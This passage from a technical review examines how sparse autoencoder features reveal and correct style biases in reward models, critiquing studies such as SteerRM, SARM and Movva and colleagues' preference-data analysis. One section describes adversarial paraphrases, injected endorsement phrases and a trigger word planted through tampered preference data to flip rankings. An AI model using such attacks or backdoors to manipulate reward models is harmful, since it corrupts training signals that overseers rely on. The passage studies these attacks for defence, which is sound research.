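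The study didn't compare the two approaches. It also relied on writing new answers and checking their scores for its evidence, as the reader proposed, and Riggs doubted that the current method would find unexpected biases across a large dataset without a hypothesis. To compare the approaches fairly, researchers could deliberately train a hidden style bias into a reward model and see which approach finds it with less work. Until someone does this, the best case for using features is that they offer a way to separate effects once an auditor suspects a bias.

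### SARM's weights

As mentioned earlier, the score of SARM, the reward model from Zhang and colleagues, is a weighted sum of feature strengths:

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the last token and wᵢ is its learned weight. Setting a feature to zero changes the score by exactly −zᵢwᵢ, so calculating its effect requires no gradients or further runs. Ranking features by influence requires both strength and weight, because a feature with half the weight and four times the strength of another contributes twice as much.

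Zhang and colleagues ran SARM on RM-Bench, collected the sentences on which features were active, and had GPT-4o describe them. They call a feature positive if its activity goes with preferred responses and negative if it goes with dispreferred ones. In all ten examples they give, the sign of the weight matches. These are some of them:

| GPT-4o's label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
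| General advice | +7.63 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| Guidance and support | +3.60 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |
| Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 |

None of the labels mentions style, but the example sentences suggest that two features may respond partly to polite endings. One example for "ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The examples for "guidance and support" include a similar offer of help and a "Take care!" SARM reads features only at the last token, so a polite closing line could affect the score through these features. In that case, a weight that looks like a reward for ethical content would be partly a style bias. The labels "calculations and programming" and "general advice" are also doubtful, because the same sentence about reusable code appears as an example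 of both.

To settle the question about endings, one could score the same answer with and without the closing offer and check how much of the difference comes from these features. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAE training does not guarantee features that match the concepts people care about. SARM's equation gives each feature's exact effect on the reward, but the feature's meaning is as uncertain as in any other SAE dictionary.

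### What happens when researchers edit a weight

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could change SARM's preferences by editing a weight. They used SAFER's method to find the feature most associated with the chosen responses in RM-Bench's safety questions, and multiplied its weight by a constant. They then scored the responses in a different dataset, RewardBench 2, and compared the chosen responses to safety prompts with all the other responses, including the rejected ones to the same prompts. Scores for the chosen safety responses rose clearly, while the distribution of scores for the other responses hardly changed.

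They conclude that the features are interpretable and allow precise control. Control follows from the equation. Multiplying weight wᵢ by c changes a response's score by

(c − 1)wᵢzᵢ

which is zero whenever the feature is inactive. With a weight of 0.0008 and a strength of 500, for example, doubling the weight adds 0.4. This would be true of any feature, including a meaningless one. The experiment's real finding is that the selected feature is active on many chosen safety responses and has little effect on the rest as a whole. That is useful, since the researchers selected it on one dataset and tested it on another, but it says little about whether "safety" is the right label.

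Many good responses to dangerous requests are refusals, so a feature for apologetic phrases could produce the same result. It would be active on "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and inactive on most answers about maths or history, but it might also be active on a harmful answer that begins with an apology. Raising its weight would then raise the scores of both the refusal and the harmful answer, without making the model prefer the refusal any more strongly. This could be hard to see in the overall distribution, which mixes the rejected safety responses with answers to other prompts. Reporting the change in the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses to each safety prompt would show it. To test the feature's label, researchers would need refusals without apologies and harmful answers with them.

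### SparseRM: features without individual weights

A reward model can use an SAE without having a weight for each feature. For SparseRM, Liu and colleagues selected 128 SAE features from an ordinary language model that were active more often on chosen responses and 128 that were active more often on rejected ones. They projected the last token's activation onto these 256 features' directions and trained a small neural network to compute a score from the projections. Because the network can combine the projections nonlinearly, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so measuring it still requires ablation or gradients.

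They also compared the selected directions with random ones:

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

The figures are percentages of preference pairs ranked correctly. Selecting features raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points, but projections onto random directions were about as accurate as the feature strengths. A large set of projections retains much of the information in an activation regardless of what the directions represent, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the score depends on the concepts the features were chosen for.

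## Which concepts turn up, and why

SAE studies have found features in reward models for bold text, thanks and repetition, but also for refusals, insults and calculations. The concepts they find depend partly on how the researchers searched and which text they used. The broadest survey, *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), covers seven preference datasets. It analyzes the data that reward models learn from, not the models themselves.

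### Findings across the studies

The table below sorts the evidence by the three questions introduced earlier. The last column gives any evidence from rankings, scores or choices on further examples. For Movva and colleagues, these are the choices of human annotators.

| Concept | Study | Responds to it? | Moves the reward? | Matches behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting marks | Sun and colleagues | Yes, in matched pairs | Yes, as a group of ten | Affects rankings on RM-Bench |
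| Formatting marks | Movva and colleagues | Yes, by a language model's judgment | Not tested | Annotators favour lists or Markdown in several datasets |
| Length and verbosity | Movva and colleagues | Spread over several features | Not tested | Mixed |
| Length and verbosity | Nagilla and colleagues | Mixed with finished answers | Not tested | Not tested |
| Politeness | Sun and colleagues | Yes, in matched pairs | Yes, as a group | Affects rankings of 200 pairs |
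| Thanks | Riggs and Brinkmann | Yes | Yes | Adding thanks raises scores |
| Agreement with the user | Riggs and Brinkmann | Yes | Yes | Conceding a point raises scores |
| Hedging | Riggs and Brinkmann | Yes, to "I don't know" | Yes | The phrase scores low |
| Hedging | Movva and colleagues | Yes, by a language model's judgment | Not tested | Annotators disfavour it in HH-RLHF |
| Repetition | Riggs and Brinkmann | Yes | Yes | Exact repeats score low |
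| Refusal and safety | Shi and colleagues | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, in a small test | Relabelling with these features changes retrained models |
| Harmful or offensive content | Zhang and colleagues | Judged from examples | Yes, negative weights | Not tested for these features |
| Technical content | Zhang and colleagues | Judged from examples | Yes, positive weight | Not tested |
| Staying on topic | Movva and colleagues | Yes, by a language model's judgment | Not tested | Annotators favour direct answers |

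None of these studies trained a policy, so the table has no evidence about what chatbots end up writing.

The evidence for substantive features is about as good as the evidence for style features. In SAFER, Shi and colleagues found features for privacy, stereotypes, insults, cybercrime and refusals of illegal requests. When they multiplied the strength of one safety feature by five, the scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 over 20 safety pairs, but by only 0.02 over 20 ordinary chat pairs. Multiplying by five adds four times the feature's normal contribution, so if the score responds linearly, the feature normally adds about 0.26 to the score of a chosen safety response.

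Their relabelling experiment also suggests that the features track content. Reversing 5 percent of the labels greatly reduced the 1B model's safety score, but its chat score went from 89.4 to 91.3. When they chose the pairs by reward gap instead, the chat score fell to 57.5.

A single feature can still mix substance with style. Zhang and colleagues print three example texts for SARM's "calculations and programming" feature, and two of them contain a boxed final answer. Two of the three examples for "harmful actions and advice" begin with a bold phrase. Three examples per feature are too few to tell whether the formatting affects the activations, but removing the boxes and bold markers from such texts and measuring the activations again would show whether it does.

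Style features may also be overrepresented in the published lists. Riggs and Brinkmann reported the features that seemed interesting enough to write test prompts for, such as those for thanks and web addresses. They mentioned many others that looked helpful, including some that seemed to respond to staying on topic or to correct grammar, but reported no tests of them.

### Looking for features in preference data

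Movva and colleagues wanted to describe what people prefer without choosing the attributes in advance. They trained a separate SAE on each dataset, as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers that summarises its text. Subtracting one response's vector from the other's gives the difference between the two.
2. An SAE with 32 features, about four of them active on each pair, learns to rebuild these differences. A feature's sign indicates which response has more of the concept.
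3. A language model names each feature from five pairs on which it is strong. Another model applies the name to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values.
4. A regression estimates how each feature relates to the label, controlling for length.

For a feature with value z and a difference in word count ℓ, the regression is

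P(first response wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. From this they calculate how much a response's chance of winning changes when it has more of the feature than its rival, with the length difference fixed. The result is a correlation, and Movva and colleagues say that the features may not cause people's choices.

The dictionary is much smaller than those in the reward-model studies because it only has to describe how two answers differ. A larger dictionary finds more concepts but also more near-duplicates. On the Community Alignment dataset, raising the number of features from 32 to 128 increased the number of distinct, well-described concepts from 24 to 72. The extra features didn't improve predictions of the labels on average across all seven datasets.

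To see how much the 32 features capture, the researchers compared them with the full embeddings and with a reward model they trained from Llama 3.2 3B on the same data. The table gives each method's AUC (0.5 is guessing) on the five datasets they analysed most closely. The last column gives the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Share |
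|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS Arena (now LMArena) | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the features recover 67 percent of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84 percent of the improvement achieved by the full embeddings. They recover much less on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Most of that loss occurs before the SAE is applied, since even the full embeddings achieve only about half of the reward model's improvement. The 2025 workshop version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, covered six datasets and found that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict.

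Two methods can predict the same labels from different information, such as bold text and the headings that come with it, so these percentages don't mean that a reward model gets 67 percent of its score from these concepts. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and code, because correctness might dominate the labels there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Removing them is reasonable for studying taste, but it probably makes style look more important than it is across all the data.

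Some independent evidence suggests that the features describe people's reasons. Some annotators for Community Alignment explained in writing why they chose a response, and the SAE never saw these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4 percent of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the response pair's four active features. The figure was 33.3 percent for four random inactive features, so many of the matches could be coincidental.

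### What each dataset can measure

Labels can only reveal a preference about something that differs between the two responses. If both responses in every pair used lists, nobody could learn from the labels whether annotators like lists. Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" for the differences that a dataset contains and "expressed preferences" for the ones that predict the labels.

Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, yet the features in PRISM mostly concern style, tone and whether the model answers at all, while those in Community Alignment mostly concern content, such as luxury travel, social justice or sustainability. Movva and colleagues think the likely reason is how the responses were produced. PRISM sampled from 21 language models independently and with a lot of randomness, while Community Alignment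 asked one model for four answers with "diverse values".

The expressed preferences differ too. These are some of the estimates for style and tone, with changes in win rate in percentage points:

| Dataset | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS Arena | Markdown formatting (+19) | Cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) |
| Community Alignment | Actionable steps over abstract advice (+17) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
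| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion (−14) |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang (+7) | Brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reflective, essay-like style (+10) | Brief reply without explanation (−28) |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Remarks about being an AI (−20) |

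Formatting has its largest effect in Community Alignment, even though the responses there vary relatively little in style. The prose-or-lists feature is active on only 16 percent of its pairs, compared with 45 percent for the Markdown feature on Arena. How often a style varies therefore doesn't determine how strongly people react to it.

Some preferences reverse between datasets. The researchers had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each dataset so that they could compare the same concepts across all of them. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Arena users strongly favoured an informal tone, the concept PRISM's annotators disliked most. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets would get conflicting signals about tone, and a feature for jokes could have a small average effect even though each group of annotators cares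 about jokes.

Annotators within one dataset also disagree. In Community Alignment, they differed most on whether they preferred prose or lists. The average annotator clearly preferred lists, but the model estimates that 18 percent preferred paragraphs. An audit that treats the average preference as correct would count theirs as an error.

Content can also mislead a reward model. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggest that the subject was irrelevant to the request. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, because most annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when the user asks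 about it, and an audit limited to style would miss this.

Movva and colleagues tested how one feature in the data, refusal, affected a trained reward model. Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of harmful answers. A reward model trained on the Arena data scored 8.9 percent on RewardBench 2's safety questions, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. After the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, a new reward model scored 46.2 percent, with no clear loss on other subjects. This shows that a feature found in the data can identify examples that shape a reward model. They didn't repeat the test for Markdown or tone, but the earlier experiment that added small numbers of bold and list pairs had shown a similar link for formatting.

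### Why style turns up so often

The concepts that turn up depend partly on the search method. Sun and colleagues searched for particular styles, and Shi and colleagues kept only safety features, so neither list can be used to estimate what share of a reward model's features concern style.

Style also varies widely between sampled responses. Two answers to the same question often contain much the same information but differ in whether they use headings. An SAE trained on differences between responses has to represent what differs, and a comparison of chosen with rejected responses can only select features that capture those differences. The contrast between PRISM and Community Alignment fits this explanation, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts, models and annotators. A proper test would sample responses to the same prompts using both sampling methods and train an SAE on each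 set.

Another likely reason is that many styles have local cues. Two asterisks are enough to identify bold text, and one of Sun and colleagues' layer-0 features responds to them even when they only separate paragraphs. Their politeness pairs probably had similar cues, since the test responses contained phrases such as "glad to help". Some of Riggs and Brinkmann's features need a little more context, such as one that responds to "No problem" only after an earlier "Thank you". It is still a conjecture that SAEs find such cues more easily than properties of a whole answer, because nobody in these studies has compared the two with the same dictionary and the same search.

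Style may also be easier to name, because another model can check a description like "uses Markdown-style formatting" more easily than one like "explains the right amount for this reader." Movva and colleagues discard features whose names fail this check, keeping between 16 and 31 of the 32 features, depending on the dataset. If the discarded features were mostly about substance, the filter would exaggerate the role of style, but they don't report what those features had in common. Automatic naming can also understate the role of style, as when a feature for Markdown headers got a name about software installation.

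Readers of Riggs and Brinkmann's study suggested further explanations. One asked whether the features looked superficial because SAEs can express only simple directions, or because preference learning is that crude. Riggs blamed the small GPT-J model and the inconsistent training data, and expected that a ChatGPT preference model would not have the same problems. Another reader suggested that the reward model might score ordinary answers more sensibly than the artificial ones in the tests, and proposed checking training pairs where a cue favors the rejected response, such as the 199 pairs in which only the chosen response contained "https://". If the reward model usually ranks these pairs correctly, other information must outweigh its penalty for web addresses. The discussion doesn't include a result for this test, so these explanations remain open.

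### Why verbosity rarely has one clean feature

Length is easy to count, but verbosity depends on what the user asked for. A rough definition is

excess length = words in the answer − words the question needs

A feature that tracks length can't show whether an answer is longer than necessary, because that depends on the question. A 200-word answer has 190 excess words if the question is about the capital of Australia and needs only 10, but none if the user wants a comparison of three phones that needs all 200. The feature gives the same reading in both cases. No single token marks the excess either, so summing or averaging a feature's activations over the answer won't recover it unless the model has already compared the answer with the question.

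Movva and colleagues' Reddit results show how length splits into several concepts. Four of the features that passed the naming check were:

| Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs where active |
|---|---|---|
| Concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | 20% |
| Detailed answer of several sentences | −10 | 30% |
| Brief reply without substance | −12 | 8% |

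The kinds of answer that do well include both short and long ones, as do the kinds that do badly. The regression controls for word count, so these estimates reflect qualities that accompany short or long answers, such as directness or a lack of substance. Movva and colleagues say that features resembling length appear as preferences when they drop this control, but they give no figures. Such a feature would measure length, and an auditor would still need to know whether the length was justified.

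Their SAE also takes only the two responses as input, so it can't represent how long an answer is relative to the question, except where the question can be inferred from the response. Adding the prompt and its interactions with the response raised the average AUC of the embeddings only from 0.717 to 0.726. On HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674, so the relation between question and answer matters there, though this could involve relevance or correctness as much as verbosity.

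A reward model receives the question as input, so it could compute whether an answer is longer than the question requires, most plausibly in its later layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that their method would extend to verbosity with suitable pairs, but they tested it only on formatting and politeness and searched only the first ten layers. Ordinary pairs of long and short answers would mostly identify features that track length. A better set would pair the same answer with two different questions, so that 200 words are appropriate for one and excessive for the other. A feature that responded only when the answer was excessive, across many topics, would be good evidence that the reward model represents verbosity separately from length.

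## Switching style features off during scoring

If a reward model's preference for formatting depends on a few features, switching them off should make formatting affect its rankings less. Sun and colleagues' SteerRM method is the most direct test of this so far. It zeroes ten formatting features while the model scores an answer, and the researchers check whether polished wrong answers still score higher than plain correct ones. A second study, of features that make preferences unstable, includes a control that SteerRM lacks.

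### How SteerRM changes a score

Sun and colleagues take the ten features with the best strength–stability scores on their 500 matched pairs, all from layers 0 to 9. Scoring a new answer then works as follows:

1. The reward model runs as usual up to a layer that contains selected features, and the dictionary encodes each token's activation there.
2. The selected features are set to zero, and the others keep their strengths.
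3. The decoder turns the result back into an activation, which replaces the original at every token except special ones.
4. The model continues, with the same edit at each later layer that contains selected features, and the usual head computes the score.

The ten features are typically spread across three to five layers. Switching them off adds 10 to 15 percent to the compute needed for scoring and doesn't change the reward model's weights.

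Because step 3 replaces the whole activation, whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct disappears along with the formatting features.

### Results on six reward models

Sun and colleagues applied the method to six reward models that use Llama 3.1 8B and measured accuracy on RM-Bench, in percent, before and after:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
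| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| Base-RM | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| Ins-RM | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

Hard accuracy rose on every model, by 3.4 to 10.3 points and by 7.3 on average. Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 points on average and Normal by 1.0. The overall average barely moved because the gains on Hard and the losses on Easy nearly canceled out.

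Removing a shortcut should produce this pattern. Stylistic polish helps the correct answer on Easy and the wrong one on Hard, so a model that rewards it less should do worse on Easy, better on Hard and about the same on Normal.

The results don't fit well with general damage to the scores, which could also bring the splits together by pushing every accuracy towards 50 percent. Such damage alone would raise Tulu's Hard accuracy from 33.9 percent, but it would also lower Tulu's Normal accuracy, which fell by only 0.2 points. Random damage also can't lift accuracy above 50 percent, and five of the six models finished above 50 on Hard.

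Much of the style preference survived the edit, though. The average gap between Easy and Hard accuracy fell from 41.9 points to 29.5, about 70 percent of its original size. Length probably accounts for part of the remaining gap. One of the three Hard comparisons in Liu and colleagues' benchmark sets a short correct answer against a long wrong one. Neither contains Markdown, so features that respond only to markup shouldn't affect the result.

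Sun and colleagues report results only for each split as a whole, so readers can't tell whether the gains came from the comparisons where formatting differs. They also don't report how much the score gap within matched pairs shrank. Both figures would test the features more directly than overall accuracy does.

### A length penalty gives a similar pattern

Easy and Hard accuracy can also converge without any edit to SAE features. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a much simpler correction, subtracting 0.001 from the score for every character in the answer. On the reward model FsfairX, this lowered Easy accuracy from 88.4 to 82.4 and raised Hard accuracy from 49.8 to 59.6, while Normal accuracy rose from 75.7 to 77.1. The penalty doesn't change the model's internals, so the same pattern in SteerRM's results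 isn't enough by itself to show that the edit removed a formatting concept.

A correction can also raise accuracy on the Hard split above accuracy on the Easy split. A more flexible length correction left FsfairX with 59.6 percent on Easy and 80.1 percent on Hard, which means the corrected scores now favoured plain, short answers.

Shinoda and colleagues mainly tested edits to individual neurons. For each of five styles, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, they found the neurons whose activations at the last token correlated most strongly with the amount of that style. They then fixed these neurons at their median values. This had little effect on RM-Bench, where Hard accuracy rose by 1.9 points on one reward model and fell by 0.8 points on FsfairX.

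The strongest correlations were mostly in early layers. The search covered every layer, so it gives stronger support than SteerRM's search of ten layers for the idea that early layers represent surface style. This is still only a correlation, and the small effects of the edits are another reason for caution.

### Gemma, politeness and larger edits

Sun and colleagues also tried the method on a reward model with a different architecture, GRM-Gemma2-2B, using the public Gemma Scope dictionaries. Hard accuracy rose from 39.1 to 44.8, Easy fell from 87.6 to 83.3, and Normal barely changed, from 68.2 to 68.1. The procedure therefore doesn't depend on Llama or on one set of dictionaries. Shinoda and colleagues' length penalty had a similar effect on a related model, raising Hard accuracy by 5.6 points and lowering Easy by 2.7.

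The researchers tested whether the method works for politeness as well as formatting. They took 200 maths and code items from RM-Bench in plain text and had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. This lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 percent. They then used a new set of matched pairs to select politeness features. Switching those features off raised accuracy on the altered items to 66.0 percent.

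These percentages correspond to 131, 122 and 132 correct rankings out of 200, so the whole effect is about ten items. Sun and colleagues also didn't run the edited model on the original items. If it scored 66 percent there too, the polite phrases no longer affected its accuracy, but if it scored 70, they still lowered accuracy by four points and the edit had raised accuracy for some other reason.

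Removing more features strengthened the main effect. As the number of formatting features removed from the Skywork model rose from 5 to 50, accuracy on the three splits moved closer together. Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0 and 74.9 percent. The overall average peaked at about 72.1 percent with 30 features removed and dropped slightly with 50.

SteerRM replaces the activations at every layer where it removes features, and a longer list of features probably spans more layers. Reconstruction error may therefore have grown along with the number of features removed. An effect that grows with that number may thus be weaker evidence of a cause than a dose-response pattern usually is.

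### The missing controls

SteerRM's effect on accuracy combines the effects of removing features and of reconstruction error. Sun and colleagues measured how much reconstruction shifts individual scores, but not its effect on RM-Bench accuracy. If reconstruction alone raised the Skywork model's Hard accuracy by 3 points, for example, removing the features would account for only 6.2 of the 9.2 points gained.

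They also didn't switch off random features for comparison. Ten features drawn at random from the dictionaries would nearly always be inactive, since only a few dozen are active at a time in each layer. Zeroing them would change almost nothing, so this run would measure the effect of reconstruction. A stricter control would use features from the same layers that are about as active as the selected ones but respond equally to Markdown and plain text. If switching those off changed the splits in the same way, the change wouldn't be specific to formatting features.

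The study does contain something close to a control by accident, in the test, described earlier, of how many matched pairs the selection needs. Each run switched off a different set of ten features. The changes in all three splits on the Skywork model, in points, were:

| Pairs used to select the features | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −8.1 | −4.6 | +0.8 |
| 100 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
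| 500 | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| 500, taken from RM-Bench | −6.9 | −0.5 | +13.2 |

Every run replaced activations with reconstructions, yet switching off the features chosen from 100 pairs hardly changed the results on any split, so reconstruction alone is unlikely to explain the 9.2-point gain. This isn't conclusive, because the feature sets may come from different layers, and reconstruction may do more harm in some layers than in others.

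In the same table, the sets from 100 and 500 pairs share six features, so most of the gain on Hard must come from the four that differ, or from removing those four together with the other six. Switching off the ten features one at a time would identify which ones the score depends on, but Sun and colleagues don't report such a test.

The larger gain from RM-Bench's own pairs should also be interpreted cautiously. The researchers selected those features using responses from the same benchmark they tested them on, although they didn't use the labels for correct and wrong answers in the selection. RM-Bench's Markdown and plain versions can also differ in length, so features chosen from these pairs may respond to more than markup. In the safety items, for example, the wrong answers average 438 tokens with Markdown and 183 without.

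### A weak rival

Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse features are necessary because a method without them failed badly. That method takes the average difference between the activations of Markdown and plain answers and subtracts it from the activations at each target layer. With this method, the Skywork model's accuracy was 20.8 percent on Easy, 54.0 on Normal and 81.5 on Hard. The six models' average accuracies ranged from 47.6 to 59.5 percent.

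Subtracting the same vector from every answer's activation is a poor way to remove a difference between answers. Suppose the amount of formatting in an activation is 3.0 for a Markdown answer and 0.2 for a plain one. Subtracting the average difference, 2.8, from both gives 0.2 and −2.6, which are still 2.8 apart. If the edit were made at the final activation, a linear head would lower both scores equally and the ranking would stay the same.

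At earlier layers, the subtraction affects rankings only because the rest of the network responds nonlinearly, and it pushes the activations of plain answers outside the range produced in training. Editing several consecutive layers makes this worse because each layer adds to the activation it receives. The difference at one layer largely persists at the next, and the method subtracts much of it again.

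The Skywork edit seems to have overcorrected for style rather than removed all information. The edited model scored 81.5 percent on Hard and 20.8 percent on Easy, so it strongly favored plain answers. A smaller subtraction might have brought the two accuracies closer together, but Sun and colleagues report only one strength.

A fairer comparison would use a method that removes from each answer the amount of formatting it contains. Fein and colleagues do this by projection, which would reduce both values in the example to zero. SteerRM outperforms constant subtraction, but that doesn't show that an SAE is needed. *BiasReducer* reports that editing the reward head along SAE directions raised RM-Bench Hard accuracy by only 0.5 points, compared with 6.2 for directions based on covariance.

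### Shared features with different effects

All six Llama reward models can use the same dictionaries, so Sun and colleagues could take the ten features they had selected on Skywork and switch them off in the other five. This table compares the result with each model's own ten features, as changes in accuracy from the unedited model, in points:

| Reward model | Easy, own features | Easy, Skywork's features | Hard, own features | Hard, Skywork's features |
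|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | −6.7 | −11.9 | +7.4 | +8.6 |
| URM | −5.6 | −11.2 | +7.3 | +14.2 |
| Base-RM | −4.2 | −13.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| Ins-RM | −3.6 | −14.8 | +6.3 | +8.2 |
| Tulu | −5.5 | −37.7 | +10.3 | +28.4 |

Accuracy on Hard rose for all five models, and Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the models share a representation of formatting. QRM and URM are weak tests of that claim because they started from Skywork reward models. Of the other three, Base-RM gained only 1.3 points on Hard and lost 13.1 on Easy.

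Switching the features off lowered Tulu's Easy accuracy from 91.9 to 54.2 and raised its Hard accuracy from 33.9 to 62.3, turning a strong preference for polished answers into a slight preference for plain ones. Normal accuracy also fell, from 73.8 to 63.4, even though both answers in a Normal pair have the same style. The edit therefore removed something that Tulu needs to recognise correct answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses these features to judge clarity or structure. Reconstruction might also damage Tulu's scores more at the layers that contain Skywork's features. A run with reconstruction but no features removed would distinguish these explanations.

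Tulu's own features did much less, closing only 16 points of its 58-point gap between Easy and Hard, even though they came from the same dictionaries and the same kind of matched pairs. The strength–stability score doesn't measure reward effects, so choosing features on Tulu doesn't select the ones that affect Tulu's scores most. The same features can respond to formatting in two reward models but have very different effects on which responses those models score higher, so an audit has to measure the reward effect again for each model.

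### Features that make preferences unstable

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) starts from failures rather than a chosen style. The researchers altered pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly, trying to keep the meaning, until the model ranked the worse answer higher. They then looked for the features that had become more active. Liu, Chen and colleagues have published the dictionaries from this work in *SAE Checkpoints for Preference Instability Detection and Mitigation*.

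They altered the pairs in three ways:

- **Paraphrase.** The gradient of the score identifies the five most influential positions in each answer, and GPT-4o rewords the text there. This repeats up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the preference flips.
- **Added phrases.** The better answer gets a warning that it may be harmful or unreliable, and the worse one gets an endorsement such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users."
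- **A hidden trigger.** The study includes a reward model trained on tampered preference data, so that a particular word in the prompt reverses its preferences.

In one paraphrase example, a user enjoys getting drunk. The better answer suggests other ways to relax, and the worse one expresses happiness that the user is enjoying it. Rewording both answers reversed their ranking. The new version of the better answer opens with "Wow" and is chattier throughout, so some of these reversals probably involve a change of tone, which this report counts as a style bias.

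On the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, paraphrasing flipped 41 percent of the correctly ranked pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and added phrases flipped 36 percent. In the tampered model, the trigger flipped 92.5 percent. The first two rates come from searches for wording that flips the ranking, so ordinary rewording should flip far fewer pairs.

The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on each reward model and used layer 12. A small classifier distinguished paraphrased pairs from unaltered ones with 94.6 percent accuracy using the features, but only 50.9 percent using the raw activations. Part of this gap may arise because the SAE sets weak features to zero before they are averaged over the answer's tokens. The average then keeps traces of a few unusual words that averaging raw activations would blur. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o,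 the feature classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5 percent, so the classifier had partly learned patterns specific to GPT-4o's writing.

### What random features can repair

The researchers tried two methods to restore the correct preferences. Feature steering, which resembles SteerRM, suppresses the 200 features whose average strength rises most in altered answers, and the model then continues from the edited reconstruction. Residual correction adds a learned weighted sum of the features to the score without changing the model's computation. The weights are trained to rank altered pairs correctly, with a penalty for any change to the scores of unaltered pairs.

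On the tampered model, they also ran feature steering with 200 random features. The table gives the percentage of flipped harmlessness pairs that each method put right:

| Alteration | Random features | Selected features | Residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 34.8 | 35.4 | 26.6 |
| Added phrases | 27.0 | 50.4 | 92.0 |
| Hidden trigger | 14.1 | 95.1 | 21.3 |

The selected features clearly matter for the trigger. For added phrases, they restored 23 points more than random features did. For paraphrases, they did almost no better than random features, so a study without the random control could have reported the 35.4 percent as a success.

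The way the researchers made the paraphrases probably explains this. The search stops at the first flip, so the worse answer often scores only slightly higher, and almost any change to the scores will restore the correct ranking of some pairs. Switching off random features also reversed 13 percent of the unaltered pairs that the model had ranked correctly. SteerRM could reshuffle close pairs in the same way, so its results need this random-feature control too.

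Feature steering can also damage the reward model's other abilities. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, suppressing the paraphrase features cut accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0 to 59.6 percent, while residual correction left it at 83.0. With suppression, accuracy on maths fell from 73.2 to 37.2 percent, but accuracy on safety rose from 92.0 to 93.1.

The researchers trained the dictionary only on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, so it may reconstruct safety answers well and maths badly. If so, much of the loss comes from poor reconstruction rather than from switching off the 200 features. Running RewardBench 2 through the same dictionary with every feature left on would show how much.

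## Sparse features compared with simpler and supervised probes

An auditor who already suspects that a reward model favours long answers can check without an SAE, because a few hundred long and short answers are enough to build a length probe. In tests so far, supervised probes like this have usually detected concepts at least as well as SAE features, and they are easier to use for correcting a bias. The case for SAEs is stronger when the auditor doesn't yet know which bias to look for.

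### Removing a style by projection

Fein and colleagues build their difference-of-means probes from the activations that enter the reward head. For length, the probe points from concise answers to verbose answers to the same questions, and they scale this direction p to length one. They then remove it from each new activation h by projection:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

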